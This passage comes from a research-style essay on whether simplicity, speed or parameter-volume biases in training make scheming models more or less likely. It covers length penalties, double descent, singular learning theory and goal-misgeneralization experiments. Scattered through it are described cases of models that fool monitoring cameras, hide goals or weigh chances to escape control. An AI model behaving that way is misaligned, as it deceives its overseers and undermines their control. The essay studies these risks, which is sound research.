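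**A speed prior does little against reward-seekers.** A reader imagined a model trained to guard a diamond that learns to fool the cameras its developers use to check on it. Shavit accepted that the speed argument doesn't cover this case. The model isn't hiding another goal while it works, so it may have no extra reasoning for a speed prior to penalise.

### Whether speed is a prior at all

Mallen and Shlegeris included speed among the priors in their post on predicting AI motivations. A reader objected that slowness can only count against a way of thinking if it lowers reward, which would make speed a selection pressure on behaviour rather than a prior. One of the post's authors agreed about some cases, such as a penalty on the length of written reasoning, but pointed out that a transformer's depth limits its serial steps whatever the reward is. Gradient descent, the author added, might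 also be somewhat biased towards shorter serial computations.

Limits on depth and running time can change either the likelihood or the prior in Bayes' rule. A length penalty can give two models different rewards even if their answers are identical, so it changes the likelihood, which measures how well each model fits training. A cap that stops the schemer from finishing a task also lowers its likelihood. A bias belongs in the prior only if it remains when both models earn the same reward.

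Adding layers may therefore be a poor test of a speed prior. Suppose the intended-goal model needs 40 layers and the schemer needs 41. Going from 40 layers to 41 makes the schemer possible even if training has no bias towards speed. Going from 60 to 80 gives both models more spare layers but leaves the difference between them at one layer. If the speed prior penalizes each step equally, the relative odds of the two models stay the same, so the experiment would not reveal a real speed bias.

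A better test would keep the depth fixed, leave plenty of spare time and vary how many extra steps one candidate needs. Researchers could build a small artificial task in which two rules fit the training data equally well and have the same description length, but the second takes one, two or three more steps to compute. If each added step halved the odds of learning the slower rule, the exchange rate for that network would be 1 bit per step. If the odds didn't change, speed would matter only through reward and the cap.

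### What volume predicts when depth changes

The volume argument doesn't say in advance whether a deeper network should favour slower computations, because adding layers changes parameter volume in several ways.

Suppose each layer doing part of a computation fixes 100 bits of weights, while each idle layer, which only passes information on unchanged, fixes 30. In a ten-layer network, a fast computation that needs four layers fixes 400 + 180 = 580 bits. A slow computation that needs six layers fixes 600 + 120 = 720 bits, so the fast one has an advantage of 140 bits. Adding ten idle layers adds 300 bits to both totals, so the difference stays the same.

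But the extra layers also give each computation more places to happen. With ten layers, there are 210 ways to choose either four or six working layers. With twenty, there are 4,845 ways to choose four and 38,760 ways to choose six, so the slower computation gains a factor of eight, or 3 bits, relative to the faster one. By this count, greater depth helps the slower computation slightly, though the faster one still has much more volume.

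Adding depth also changes what random networks compute, and could strengthen or weaken their bias towards simple functions, depending on the scale of the weights and the architecture. Suppose each layer multiplies a small difference between two inputs by 1.2. The difference grows about 6-fold over ten layers and 38-fold over twenty, so the deeper network is more likely to treat similar inputs differently. If each layer multiplies the difference by 0.8, only 11% remains after ten layers and 1% after twenty, which favours functions whose outputs hardly vary. Larger random weights tend to increase differences, which is probably why the bias towards simple functions weakened with larger weights in the ten-layer networks of Mingard, Rees and colleagues.

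Each extra step may also reduce volume in a single-pass network, where repeating a computation takes new components. If a schemer has to plan twice, once to decide to perform well and once to do the task, it may need a second planning circuit. If each extra step required 5 bits of fixed weights, ten extra steps would cancel a 50-bit advantage from a simpler goal.

A model that writes out its reasoning reuses the same weights for every token, so it can plan twice with a single planning circuit. If schemers are less likely because they need extra circuitry, the volume argument predicts that more written reasoning should raise their likelihood more than additional layers would. A prior that penalizes every serial step equally, wherever it occurs, predicts no such difference. Researchers could test this by giving models the same number of extra serial steps, either as written reasoning or as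 additional layers.

### Shortcuts in place of long computations

A limit on running time may change how a model does a task without changing its goal, because the number of steps a task needs depends on the method. For example, computing the parity of 1,024 bits takes 1,023 serial steps if the bits are combined one after another. It takes only 10 if the bits are combined in pairs, then the results are combined in pairs, and so on, because each round runs in parallel. A depth limit can therefore rule out the first method and still allow the second.

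Some shortcuts only work on the training data. Hubinger's example in *Musings on the Speed Prior* is a model that learns how spheres bounce in a box. If spheres mostly collide with their neighbours during training, a simplicity prior favours one general rule for any two spheres, while a speed prior favours checking only those neighbours, which saves time but fails once the spheres mix. He adds that training varied enough to include plenty of mixing would remove the problem.

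In this example, running faster makes the model's prediction worse without changing its goal. A researcher who saw only the failure might mistake it for a change in goal. Experiments on running time therefore need to check whether a model that behaves differently can still do the task properly.

### Penalties on written reasoning

*Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up of experiments from early 2026, shows what a soft penalty does to language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on maths problems with the reward

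R = accuracy × (1 − α × σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The number z is how many standard deviations a response's length is above or below the average for correct responses to the same problem, and σ maps z to a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.4, a correct response of average length earns 0.80. A correct response one standard deviation longer earns about 0.71, and one standard deviation shorter earns about 0.89.

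The researchers then tested whether the models' written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it showed what the answer depended on. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. They counted the reasoning as faithful if it openly relied on the hint. Faithfulness rose as the penalty made the models' reasoning shorter. Shorter responses tend to be more faithful, which explains part of the increase, but under the strongest penalty about 59% of it remained after the researchers allowed for length.

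*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about faithfulness. The later researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in measurement. The earlier study searched for words such as "professor", so it counted reasoning as faithful even when the reasoning mentioned the hint and then claimed to ignore it. When the later researchers applied their own standard to the earlier models, faithfulness also rose with the penalty.

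A speed argument might predict this result, since hiding a reason can take more words than giving it. But the result is weak evidence about schemers. The researchers had no reason to think any of the models had a hidden long-term goal, and a model's honesty about a hint is weak evidence of what it would do with a chance to escape control. On tasks involving fraud or deception, the penalised models gave more short, flat refusals and fewer nuanced ones. The overall refusal rate changed only slightly, and in different directions for different models.

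A token penalty also misses any reasoning that fits between two tokens. Carlsmith's example network can perform up to 10,000 serial steps per token, so a ten-step decision to perform well doesn't lengthen the text. Hubinger argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that training a model to write out its reasoning doesn't stop each pass through the network from being deceptive. The penalty should matter more for schemers that have to think at length, for example about whether an opportunity to escape is a trap.

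### When less computation means less capability

A limit on computation might eliminate scheming only by making the model less capable. A model with too few layers may not understand that it is in training, or may be unable to make the long-term plans that scheming requires. Proponents of the simplicity argument could accept this result and keep their view, because their argument is about models that have both abilities. Carlsmith notes that some ways of limiting running time come close to using less capable models, which would also reduce scheming.

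Trading depth for width is one way to reduce this problem. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* cites scaling research that found roughly equal performance across a wide range of width-to-depth ratios. Researchers could therefore compare a deep, narrow network with a shallow, wide one that does the same tasks equally well. But the wide network can do more work in parallel, so this comparison tests only whether serial steps matter.

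Penalties on the length of written reasoning can also leave accuracy almost unchanged. With the method in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, a model with 7 billion parameters used 30% fewer tokens on one set of maths problems and lost 1% in accuracy. On an easier set, it used about half as many tokens with similar accuracy. *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) describes a penalty that starts only once training accuracy is improving steadily, and applies only to correct responses much longer than the shortest correct one. It shortened responses by 40% on logic problems while performance rose by 14 points, and by 33% on maths problems with no loss in performance.

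Equal accuracy on the training tasks doesn't guarantee equal capability elsewhere. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* tested models on counting the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained exactly one. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with a length penalty, its accuracy fell to 84%, although it did as well as before on a test of competition maths. In half of the wrong answers, the model had decided at the start to check whole paragraphs at a time. The paper estimates the difference in accuracy at about 2.3 standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

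When the researchers told the penalised model to think step by step, it went back to checking every word. It could still use its old method, so the penalty had only changed which one it chose. A similar check could help separate speed from capability in an experiment on goals. After training a model under a length penalty, researchers could encourage it to reason at length and then put it in a situation where a schemer and an intended-goal model would act differently. If it schemed only when it reasoned at length, the penalty would have suppressed the reasoning and left the goal in place. If it didn't scheme even then, but could still make equally long plans on other tasks, lost capability would be a less likely explanation for the lack of scheming. Researchers can't run this check on a network trained with fewer layers, because adding layers would require further training.

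## What larger networks, more data and longer training should change

Developers usually scale up a model by enlarging the network, adding data and training for more steps at once. If the learned goal then changes, nobody can tell which of the three was responsible. The predictions of the simplicity, speed and volume arguments also differ for each factor, so an experiment has to vary network size, data and training length separately.

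### Larger networks and double descent

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger predicts that as networks grow, training will favour simplicity more and speed less. A larger network can do more computation, so it can use an algorithm that is shorter but slower. He expects such algorithms to do better on new inputs. He thinks simplicity favours schemers and speed counts against them, so larger networks should be more likely to scheme.

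Hubinger's main evidence is double descent. As a network grows, its errors on new examples fall, then rise, then fall again. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can only just fit its training data. In his example, language models with internal representations of different sizes learned to translate, and their training loss levelled off at about the size where their test loss was worst. He treats the smallest network that fits the data as a stand-in for what a speed prior would favour. He concludes that a speed prior would favour poor models, because real-world data follow rules that are simple rather than quick to compute.

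The size of a network's internal representation is a poor stand-in for the number of serial steps it takes. A larger representation adds parameters and allows more arithmetic in parallel, but it doesn't add layers, so the number of serial steps stays the same. The result is therefore evidence against choosing the fewest parameters, but it doesn't show what would happen if training favoured fewer steps. The smallest network that fits the data also has very few ways to fit it, so an inductive bias of any kind can have little effect on which one training finds.

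Hubinger gave an explanation of double descent in a 2019 post, *Inductive biases stick around*. He imagines a learner that always picks the most probable candidate by Bayes' rule while its set of candidates keeps growing. At first, new candidates win by fitting the data better. Once some candidates fit perfectly, a new one can win only by having a higher prior probability. Suppose the data contain some noise, and that three candidates become available in this order as the network grows:

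| Candidate | Description length | Bits lost through poor fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough rule | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| Memorised examples, including the noise | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Good rule with a list of exceptions | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The learner moves from the rough rule to memorising and gets worse on new examples. Then it moves to the good rule and improves. If the candidates became available in order of description length instead, the good rule would come before memorising, and the learner would never settle on memorising. Hubinger therefore predicts that double descent would disappear if researchers could add models in order of simplicity. This is untested, and a test would require a way to rank networks by simplicity.

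The 2019 post concludes that among networks with no training error, larger ones are simpler, at least if we ignore the noise in their weights. One reader objected that double descent appears only when training continues far longer than necessary. Developers often stop training when performance on held-out examples stops improving, and when they do, performance rises steadily with network size.

Another reader pointed out that "simple" can mean smooth or short to describe. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. Penalising large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, and storing the weights less precisely does the reverse. If larger networks only learn smoother functions, double descent gives no reason to expect them to learn goals with shorter descriptions.

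Some readers also wondered whether a proper Bayesian learner would show double descent at all. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) argues that double descent is compatible with a Bayesian preference for simpler models. Models with very many parameters can still predict well because of the prior over the parameters within each model. This removes an apparent conflict with Occam's razor but doesn't establish which prior real training resembles.

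### Adding width without adding steps

An experimenter could test Hubinger's prediction more cleanly by widening a network without changing its depth. If the prior counts serial steps, the extra width shouldn't change the odds between two goals, unless it lets a schemer do its extra reasoning in parallel with the task. If the prior counts description length, the odds also shouldn't change, provided both goals already fit in the narrower network.

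A wider network might still scheme more just because the narrower one was too small to hold a schemer's knowledge and do its planning, so the experimenter would need to start with a network that can already do both.

The volume argument makes no general prediction about width. If the added weights can vary equally freely in intended-goal models and schemers, the odds between the two stay the same, but small differences per neuron add up. For example, if each extra neuron reduces the volume of intended-goal models by 1 bit and that of schemers by 1.01 bits, a thousand extra neurons shift the odds towards intended-goal models by 10 bits, a factor of about 1,000.

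### More data and the free energy

More data should change the odds under the volume argument even if none of the new examples distinguishes between the goals. To see why, take a region of weight space whose best setting has an average loss of L per example. In a Bayesian posterior, the weight of each setting falls exponentially with its total loss over all n examples. Settings whose average loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n therefore contribute little, and the region's share of the posterior is roughly

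e^(−nL) × V(1/n)

where V(1/n) is the volume of the settings whose loss is within 1/n of the best. This volume shrinks as n^(−λ), where λ is the learning coefficient. Taking the negative natural logarithm gives the free energy of singular learning theory, up to a constant and some smaller terms:

free energy = nL + λ ln n

The region with the lower free energy is more probable. The first term measures fit, and the second measures how precisely the weights have to be set to achieve that fit. The corresponding sum for a description-length prior is

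nL + K ln 2

where K is the description length in bits. K does not depend on the number of examples.

If two goals fit equally well, the first terms cancel. A description-length prior then keeps the odds constant however much data the developers add. So does a speed prior with a fixed penalty per step. A volume posterior multiplies the odds by a power of n. With learning coefficients 2 apart, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples changes the odds by a factor of

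(1,000,000 / 10,000)² = 10,000

in favour of the goal with the lower coefficient. That is as large a change as shortening this goal by about 13 bits would make under a description-length prior.

More data can change which goal has more volume. In the earlier example of two solutions, A had a learning coefficient of 10 and a fixed penalty of 50 bits, while B had a coefficient of 12 and no fixed penalty. If the tolerance is 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, B has more volume until n reaches about 34 million, when A overtakes it.

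Researchers could test these divergent predictions in a small network by training many copies on data that two rules fit equally well, varying only the number of examples, n, and counting how often each rule appears. If training samples from a volume posterior, a plot of the log odds of the two rules against ln n should be a straight line whose slope is the difference between their learning coefficients. Under a fixed description-length prior, the line should be flat. If description length instead means the number of bits needed to store the weights precisely enough, the line should also slope, because the necessary precision increases with n.

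Weight decay could spoil this test, because when developers average the loss over examples, a fixed weight decay coefficient acts as a stronger prior as the number of examples grows. They would have to divide the coefficient by 100 to keep the prior constant when going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples.

If one goal fits slightly better, it can win once there are enough data. Suppose its average loss is lower by 0.01, which means that it gives the right answers about 1% more probability, but its learning coefficient is higher by 40. The two free energies are equal when

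0.01n = 40 ln n

which happens near 43,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, the better fit is worth 100 and the higher coefficient costs about 368, so the other goal is far more probable. With 100,000 examples, the figures are 1,000 and about 461, and the better-fitting goal wins.

A description-length prior also predicts a switch like this, so observing one wouldn't favour volume over simplicity. If the better-fitting goal took 500 more bits to describe, the switch would happen at around 35,000 examples. Without independent estimates of the coefficients and description lengths, we couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

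In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger argues that priors still matter as datasets grow, because all the improvement beyond the interpolation threshold comes from the prior. A reader replied that for a network of fixed size, more data should still reduce the influence of inductive bias. Both can be right, because the reader assumes that the new examples help identify the correct model, and examples that two goals fit equally well do not help.

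### Longer training on the same data

Training for more steps on the same data changes neither the prior nor how well each candidate can fit the data. It can only change how close training gets to the posterior. Developers often train language models on new examples at every step, so longer training also means more data. A test of training length alone therefore has to reuse a fixed set of examples.

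Suppose a network first memorises its training examples, although the posterior favours a general rule by 1,000 to 1. If the network has a 10% chance of switching to the general rule in every 10,000 further steps, about 10% of runs will have switched after 10,000 steps and about 65% after 100,000. The posterior odds stay at 1,000 to 1 throughout, so this increase would not show that longer training strengthens the preference for the general rule.

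Grokking is consistent with this account. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) argues that the two phenomena have the same cause, an inductive bias towards patterns that generalise better but take longer to learn. These patterns can take over when training is longer, as in grokking, or when the network is larger, as in double descent. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares training to cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes glass instead of forming crystals. In this analogy, gradient descent cools the weights too fast and traps the network in a solution that doesn't generalise, and grokking is a slow relaxation towards solutions with more volume.

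If this is right, a short run may show which goal is quickest to learn rather than which one the prior favours. By default, the simplicity and volume arguments predict that longer training should make schemers more common, while the speed argument predicts that it should make them less common. But grokking is weak evidence about which prior applies, because the general rule in these arithmetic tasks probably has a shorter description and more volume than a memorised table.

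The volume argument predicts a move towards larger volumes only among solutions that fit equally well. This is consistent with Scherlis and Belrose's finding that local volume usually falls during training, because a network that is still improving its fit needs increasingly precise weights.

Training may also never reach the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose note that stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a version of gradient descent with suitable added noise, samples from the posterior in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary training has a different kind of noise, so it may not approach the same distribution however long it runs. Extra steps can also make little difference. For example, the accuracy of Das and colleagues' image classifiers still depended on their starting weights after 5,000 passes through the data.

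### Comparing trained networks with random ones

The most direct test of whether training follows volume is to compare trained networks with random networks that fit the same data. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues did this with a method they called Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. This samples from the posterior without gradient descent. They reported that the random networks did about as well on new examples as trained networks with a similar loss, and argued that good generalisation comes mainly from volume.

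The method works only for tiny datasets. With two classes, a random guesser has a 1 in 65,536 chance of labelling 16 examples correctly. With ten classes and 30 examples, the chance is 1 in 10^30. Random networks can do better or worse, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison with 2,000 small image classifiers for each method. The training set contained 16 images of zeros and sevens from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, trained networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and random ones 82.8%. With standard starting weights, trained networks averaged 96.3%, while the random networks' average hardly changed.

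The original starting weights were too large. They made the outputs so confident that the loss became tiny as soon as the network classified every training image correctly. The gradients then almost vanished, and training stopped with some images still very close to the boundary between the classes. Random networks don't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which class the network predicts.

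Peleg and Hein also trained random networks that already fitted the data, and nearly all of them became more accurate on new images. If ordinary training sampled from the same posterior as Guess and Check, this further training should have left their average accuracy unchanged. The result is strong evidence against the most extreme form of the volume hypothesis for these networks, but it depends on how we define fit. Guess and Check treats all networks without training errors as equal, while the loss used in training is also lower when correct answers are more confident. A posterior based on that loss would favour networks with a wider margin around the decision boundary, so it might be closer to what training finds.

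Differences in training length may also explain part of the conflict with Mingard and colleagues, who found close agreement between trained and random networks. In their main experiments, they stopped training each network once it made no training errors, while Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data, which gave the margin time to grow. When Peleg and Hein trained networks for only one pass, the range of losses was similar to that of random networks, though the trained networks were still more accurate at the same loss. Peleg and Hein add that Mingard and colleagues' approximation for random networks is exact only for infinitely wide ones.

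### Estimating how many networks generalise

To study larger datasets, researchers need to estimate the number of good and bad networks without waiting for random draws to find them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, adapted methods from physics to estimate the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test performance. Entropy here is the logarithm of that volume. On four tasks, the typical networks with low training loss matched or outperformed trained networks. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that this advantage is larger in narrower networks.

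Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggested in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that Peleg and Hein disagreed with Yang and colleagues because the two groups had used different amounts of data. Pakman and colleagues tested this with 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. Every weight in their networks was either −1 or +1, so they could measure volume by counting networks. Their base network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings.

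They estimated the counts with the Wang-Landau algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Start with the same estimated count for every combination of training and test accuracy.
2. Flip a few weights at random, usually between three and nine, and measure the new network's accuracies.
3. Accept the change with a probability equal to the old combination's estimated count divided by the new one's, or always if this ratio is above 1.
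4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor, initially about 2.7, to discourage the walk from returning there.
5. When the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, reduce the factor to its square root and continue until it is almost 1.

If one combination contains 1,000 times as many networks as another, random flips will reach the larger one far more often. The walk can visit both equally often only if its estimates of their sizes differ by about the same factor, so the estimates gradually approach the true ratios. Pakman and colleagues limited the walk to networks with at most five training errors and to a ten-point range of test accuracy, but some runs still took more than three weeks.

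They then used the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors as the result for random sampling. For the base network on MNIST, they found the following accuracies, in per cent. Full-batch training uses all the examples at each step, and mini-batch training uses a small group.

| Training images | Random | Mini-batch training | Gap | Full-batch training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
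| 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 27.4 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 11.7 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 6.7 | 88.5 | 13.5 |

As the data grew, the advantage of training shrank and the random networks' accuracies clustered more tightly around the most common value. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the bias of the architecture matters more as data increase.

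The gap to mini-batch training did not shrink steadily in every case. In a deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 16.7 points to 6.5 and then rose to 7.1. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the base network's gap fell from 24.6 points to 7.3 and then rose to 8.4. These small rises could be noise, since the accuracy of mini-batch training varied by several points between runs.

Whether trained networks' advantage over random ones shrinks with more data also depends on how we measure it. With 30 MNIST images, random networks made about 1.7 times as many errors as networks from full-batch training. With 600 images, they made about 2.2 times as many, although the full-batch gap in percentage points fell by more than half. For mini-batch training, the ratio fell from about 1.6 to 1.4. These results make it hard to say whether the error rates of random and trained networks would converge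 with much larger datasets.

Differences in network width, as well as in the amount of data, may explain some of the earlier disagreement. Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the examples Yang and colleagues studied, the advantage of random networks disappeared once the network was wide enough.

Binary weights limit how far the results apply to ordinary networks. Gradient descent makes small adjustments, which is impossible when a weight can only be −1 or +1. Pakman and colleagues therefore used a method that adjusts a continuous copy of the weights and uses only their signs in the network. This may find worse solutions than ordinary training. Binary weights also can't shrink under weight decay. And because each network is a separate point, we can't measure how volume changes as the permitted loss approaches zero, so the experiments can't test the power of n that the free energy predicts.

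Other work supports the claim that random networks generalise when they have enough data. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) gives a training set size above which random networks that fit the data should generalise. Its experiments drew 1,000 random networks with low training loss in each of three settings, and the results were consistent with the theory. But these were linear networks learning from another linear network, which is a much easier problem than learning to recognise images.

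### Wider and deeper random networks

Random sampling can also separate the effect of network size on volume from its effect on gradient descent. Peleg and Hein found that trained networks did better on new images when they were wider, but that width made almost no difference to randomly sampled networks. They attribute the benefit to gradient descent, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks. If they are right, some of the improvement that Hubinger credits to simplicity may come from larger margins instead.

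Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that picking a random network that fits the data can be useless when networks are wide. They studied networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. As the layers get wider, the entries of a random network's table become almost independent, so matching the measurements reveals nothing about the rest of the table. A random network that matches them does no better than one chosen without looking at the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent still succeeds in a simple case of the same problem.

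They also proved that depth can have the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices tends to produce a table in which every row is a multiple of the same row. If the correct table has this form, deeper random networks are more likely to reconstruct it, and their chance of failure falls at least as fast as 1/depth. Experiments on tables with 25 entries and 15 measurements agreed with both results.

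The proofs cover a narrow range of cases. The width result assumes a fixed tolerance for training error, so random sampling might still work with a stricter one. The depth result requires a linear network and a correct table of the simplest form. Still, they show that the volume argument has no single prediction for larger networks, even on one task.

Experiments on other tasks also gave mixed results. Peleg and Hein found that depth made random networks worse, while Pakman and colleagues found that it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), deeper random networks did better at separating points on a spiral. Unlike Peleg and Hein, Pakman and colleagues also found that wider random networks were slightly more accurate in five of six comparisons.

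### Testing goals instead of accuracy

All these comparisons measure performance on new examples of the same kind as the training data. A CoinRun agent that runs right and one that seeks the coin would both succeed on new levels where the coin is at the right. Random and trained networks could therefore have the same accuracy but different goals. Pakman and colleagues raise a related objection, that how well a network generalises depends on the test inputs as well as the training set. They regard the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions, not as a separate explanation.

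Estimates of the volume around a single trained network don't solve this problem. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that many small solutions can together occupy more volume than one large solution, and the volume argument relies on there being many possible schemer goals.

Researchers could adapt the Wang-Landau algorithm to measure the volume of all the solutions that follow each of two rules. They would train small networks on examples that both rules fit equally well, and set aside inputs on which the rules give different answers. They would replace test accuracy in the algorithm with the share of these inputs on which a network follows the first rule. This would give the ratio of the two volumes, which they could compare with how often ordinary training finds each rule. Repeating the comparison with more examples, wider networks or longer training could show whether each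 change affects the volumes or only how closely the results of training match them.

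## Experiments on what models learn to pursue

Most experiments on inductive bias use classifiers, which have no goals to measure. A smaller number train agents or language models on data that fit two goals or dispositions, then test them in situations where the two lead to different behaviour. Few of these experiments were designed to compare the simplicity, speed and volume arguments, so a result consistent with one argument is often consistent with the others.

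### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It generally chose the gem. The agent may have learned to seek yellow things because colour is simpler than shape, but this result alone does not establish that.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied this with more than 1,000 agents in a smaller maze. For each main experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. An agent heading for one object steps on another by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted an agent as fully preferring an object if it chose that object in 80% of mazes.

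Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. When the line was green, many chose the line and others still chose the gem. This is probably because an agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid. An agent that relies on the red grid can hardly see a green line, so it goes for the gem, while one that relies on the green grid can see both objects. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures and offered a red line against a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

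So the goal was probably "bright in the red grid" all along, rather than "yellow". For a network that receives its pictures in this form, "bright in the red grid" is a shorter description, plausibly quicker to compute, and plausibly leaves more weights free. All three arguments could therefore have predicted this goal, though none gives an obvious reason to favour red over green on a black background. The result is evidence only against ranking goals by how simple they sound in English.

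Repeating training with different seeds can also measure prior odds. If 100 agents split evenly between two goals, the log odds are zero, with a standard error of about 0.3 bits. Measuring the odds of rare goals takes more runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well, which corresponds to odds of about 9 bits. A goal that was 20 bits behind would appear about once in a million runs, so this method can't measure large gaps.

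*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite preference in agents trained to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. In tests on 276 pairs of objects, shape usually mattered more than colour, which agrees with earlier work on image networks. The agents' choices were fairly coherent, since a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. The study used one architecture and one seed per agent, but it shows that an argument for colour over shape has to start from the pictures and the network, not just the words "colour" and "shape".

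### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young also trained agents on two objects in sequence, which tests path dependence. They describe the results with a simple model in which each feature of an object has a value, and training raises these values until they add up to a fixed total for the object. More salient features receive a larger share of each increase.

Suppose the total is 1 and shape receives four-fifths of every increase. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 0.8 and "red" a value of 0.2. If the agent then trains on a red diamond, "red" already supplies 0.2, so only 0.8 is missing. "Diamond" gains 0.64 and "red" rises to 0.36. If "blue" has no value, the agent will prefer a blue cross to a blue diamond, although a diamond was its most recent goal. If the two stages were reversed, it would prefer the blue diamond.

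The real agents showed the same kinds of effect. Values from the first stage persisted, a shared feature held back the learning of new ones, and swapping the stages could change the final preferences considerably. This is a problem for all three arguments, because a prior combined with all the training data gives the same answer whatever order the data comes in. The problem may be modest, though, since a version of the model that ignored the order predicted the agents' preferences almost as well.

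An agent may also have more than one goal at once. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. The network pursued several goals depending on the context, and it represented them redundantly in many places. This result is closer to the collection of habits that Belrose and Pope expect than to the single goal in Hubinger's three-part model, and it makes "the length of the goal" hard to define.

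### How much evidence changes the goal

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change what the agent pursued. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the corresponding share from 0.001% to 10% in three grid worlds. In two of them, a mouse had to find cheese, which was usually in the top left corner in one and on a dish in the other. In the third, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and the tempting mistake was to collect more keys than there were chests.

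With standard training, the agents pursued the wrong goal until the share of levels that distinguished the two goals reached about 10% in the corner and key worlds and about 1% in the dish world. The researchers also tried methods that keep returning to levels where the agent earns much less reward than it could. These methods found the distinguishing levels and used them more often, and in the corner world all of them produced cheese-seeking agents when these were 1% of the levels. Using those levels more often changes how well each goal fits the agent's training, so the result doesn't show which goal the prior favours.

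The effect of longer training is more informative. Suppose the prior favours the wrong goal by 1,000 bits and each informative level provides one bit of evidence against it. The agent then needs 1,000 informative levels to offset the prior. That is 1% of 100,000 levels or 0.1% of a million, so ten times as much training should lower the necessary share tenfold. The volume argument leads to nearly the same prediction, because the advantage of a lower learning coefficient grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

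But Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training for substantially longer made the agents only slightly more robust in the dish world. This counts against all three arguments as numerical models of this kind of training. One possible reason is that agents in reinforcement learning generate their own experience. An agent that already runs straight to the dish will rarely find cheese elsewhere, so it may learn less from each informative level than the calculation assumes.

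### Singular learning theory for agents

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended singular learning theory from prediction to action by replacing the loss with regret, the difference between an agent's average reward and the most it could earn. The free energy is still nG + λ ln n, but G is now the regret, λ the learning coefficient and n the number of episodes. An agent with lower regret but a higher learning coefficient therefore has the lower free energy only once there are enough episodes. If the coefficients differ by 203, this happens at about 250,000 episodes when the regrets differ by 0.01, and at about 3 million when they differ by 0.001.

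To test the theory, they trained agents to find cheese in an open 11 by 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in a random cell with probability 0.6 and otherwise in the top left corner. Training tended to go through three stages separated by fairly sudden changes. The table gives the mean estimated learning coefficient at each stage across 25 agents.

| Stage | Behaviour | Learning coefficient |
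|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell at each change while the coefficient rose, as the theory predicts. The first change also came later when the researchers made delayed rewards nearly as valuable as immediate ones. That fits the formula, because a detour then loses less reward and the difference in regret is smaller.

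The result would have counted against the volume argument if better agents had had lower coefficients, but it doesn't favour volume over simplicity or speed. Moving up or left at random requires no information about the cheese, so the first stage also has the shortest description and needs the least computation. The agents at different stages also earned different rewards, so the experiment tests the trade-off between reward and complexity rather than the choice between equally good goals.

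To test the volume argument, researchers could estimate the coefficients of a corner-seeker and a cheese-seeker on levels where the cheese is always in the corner. Both agents earn the maximum reward on these levels, but an agent trained only on them learns to seek the corner. If the corner-seeker had the higher coefficient, that would count against the volume argument. The estimates would need care because nothing on these levels penalises small changes that turn one kind of agent into the other.

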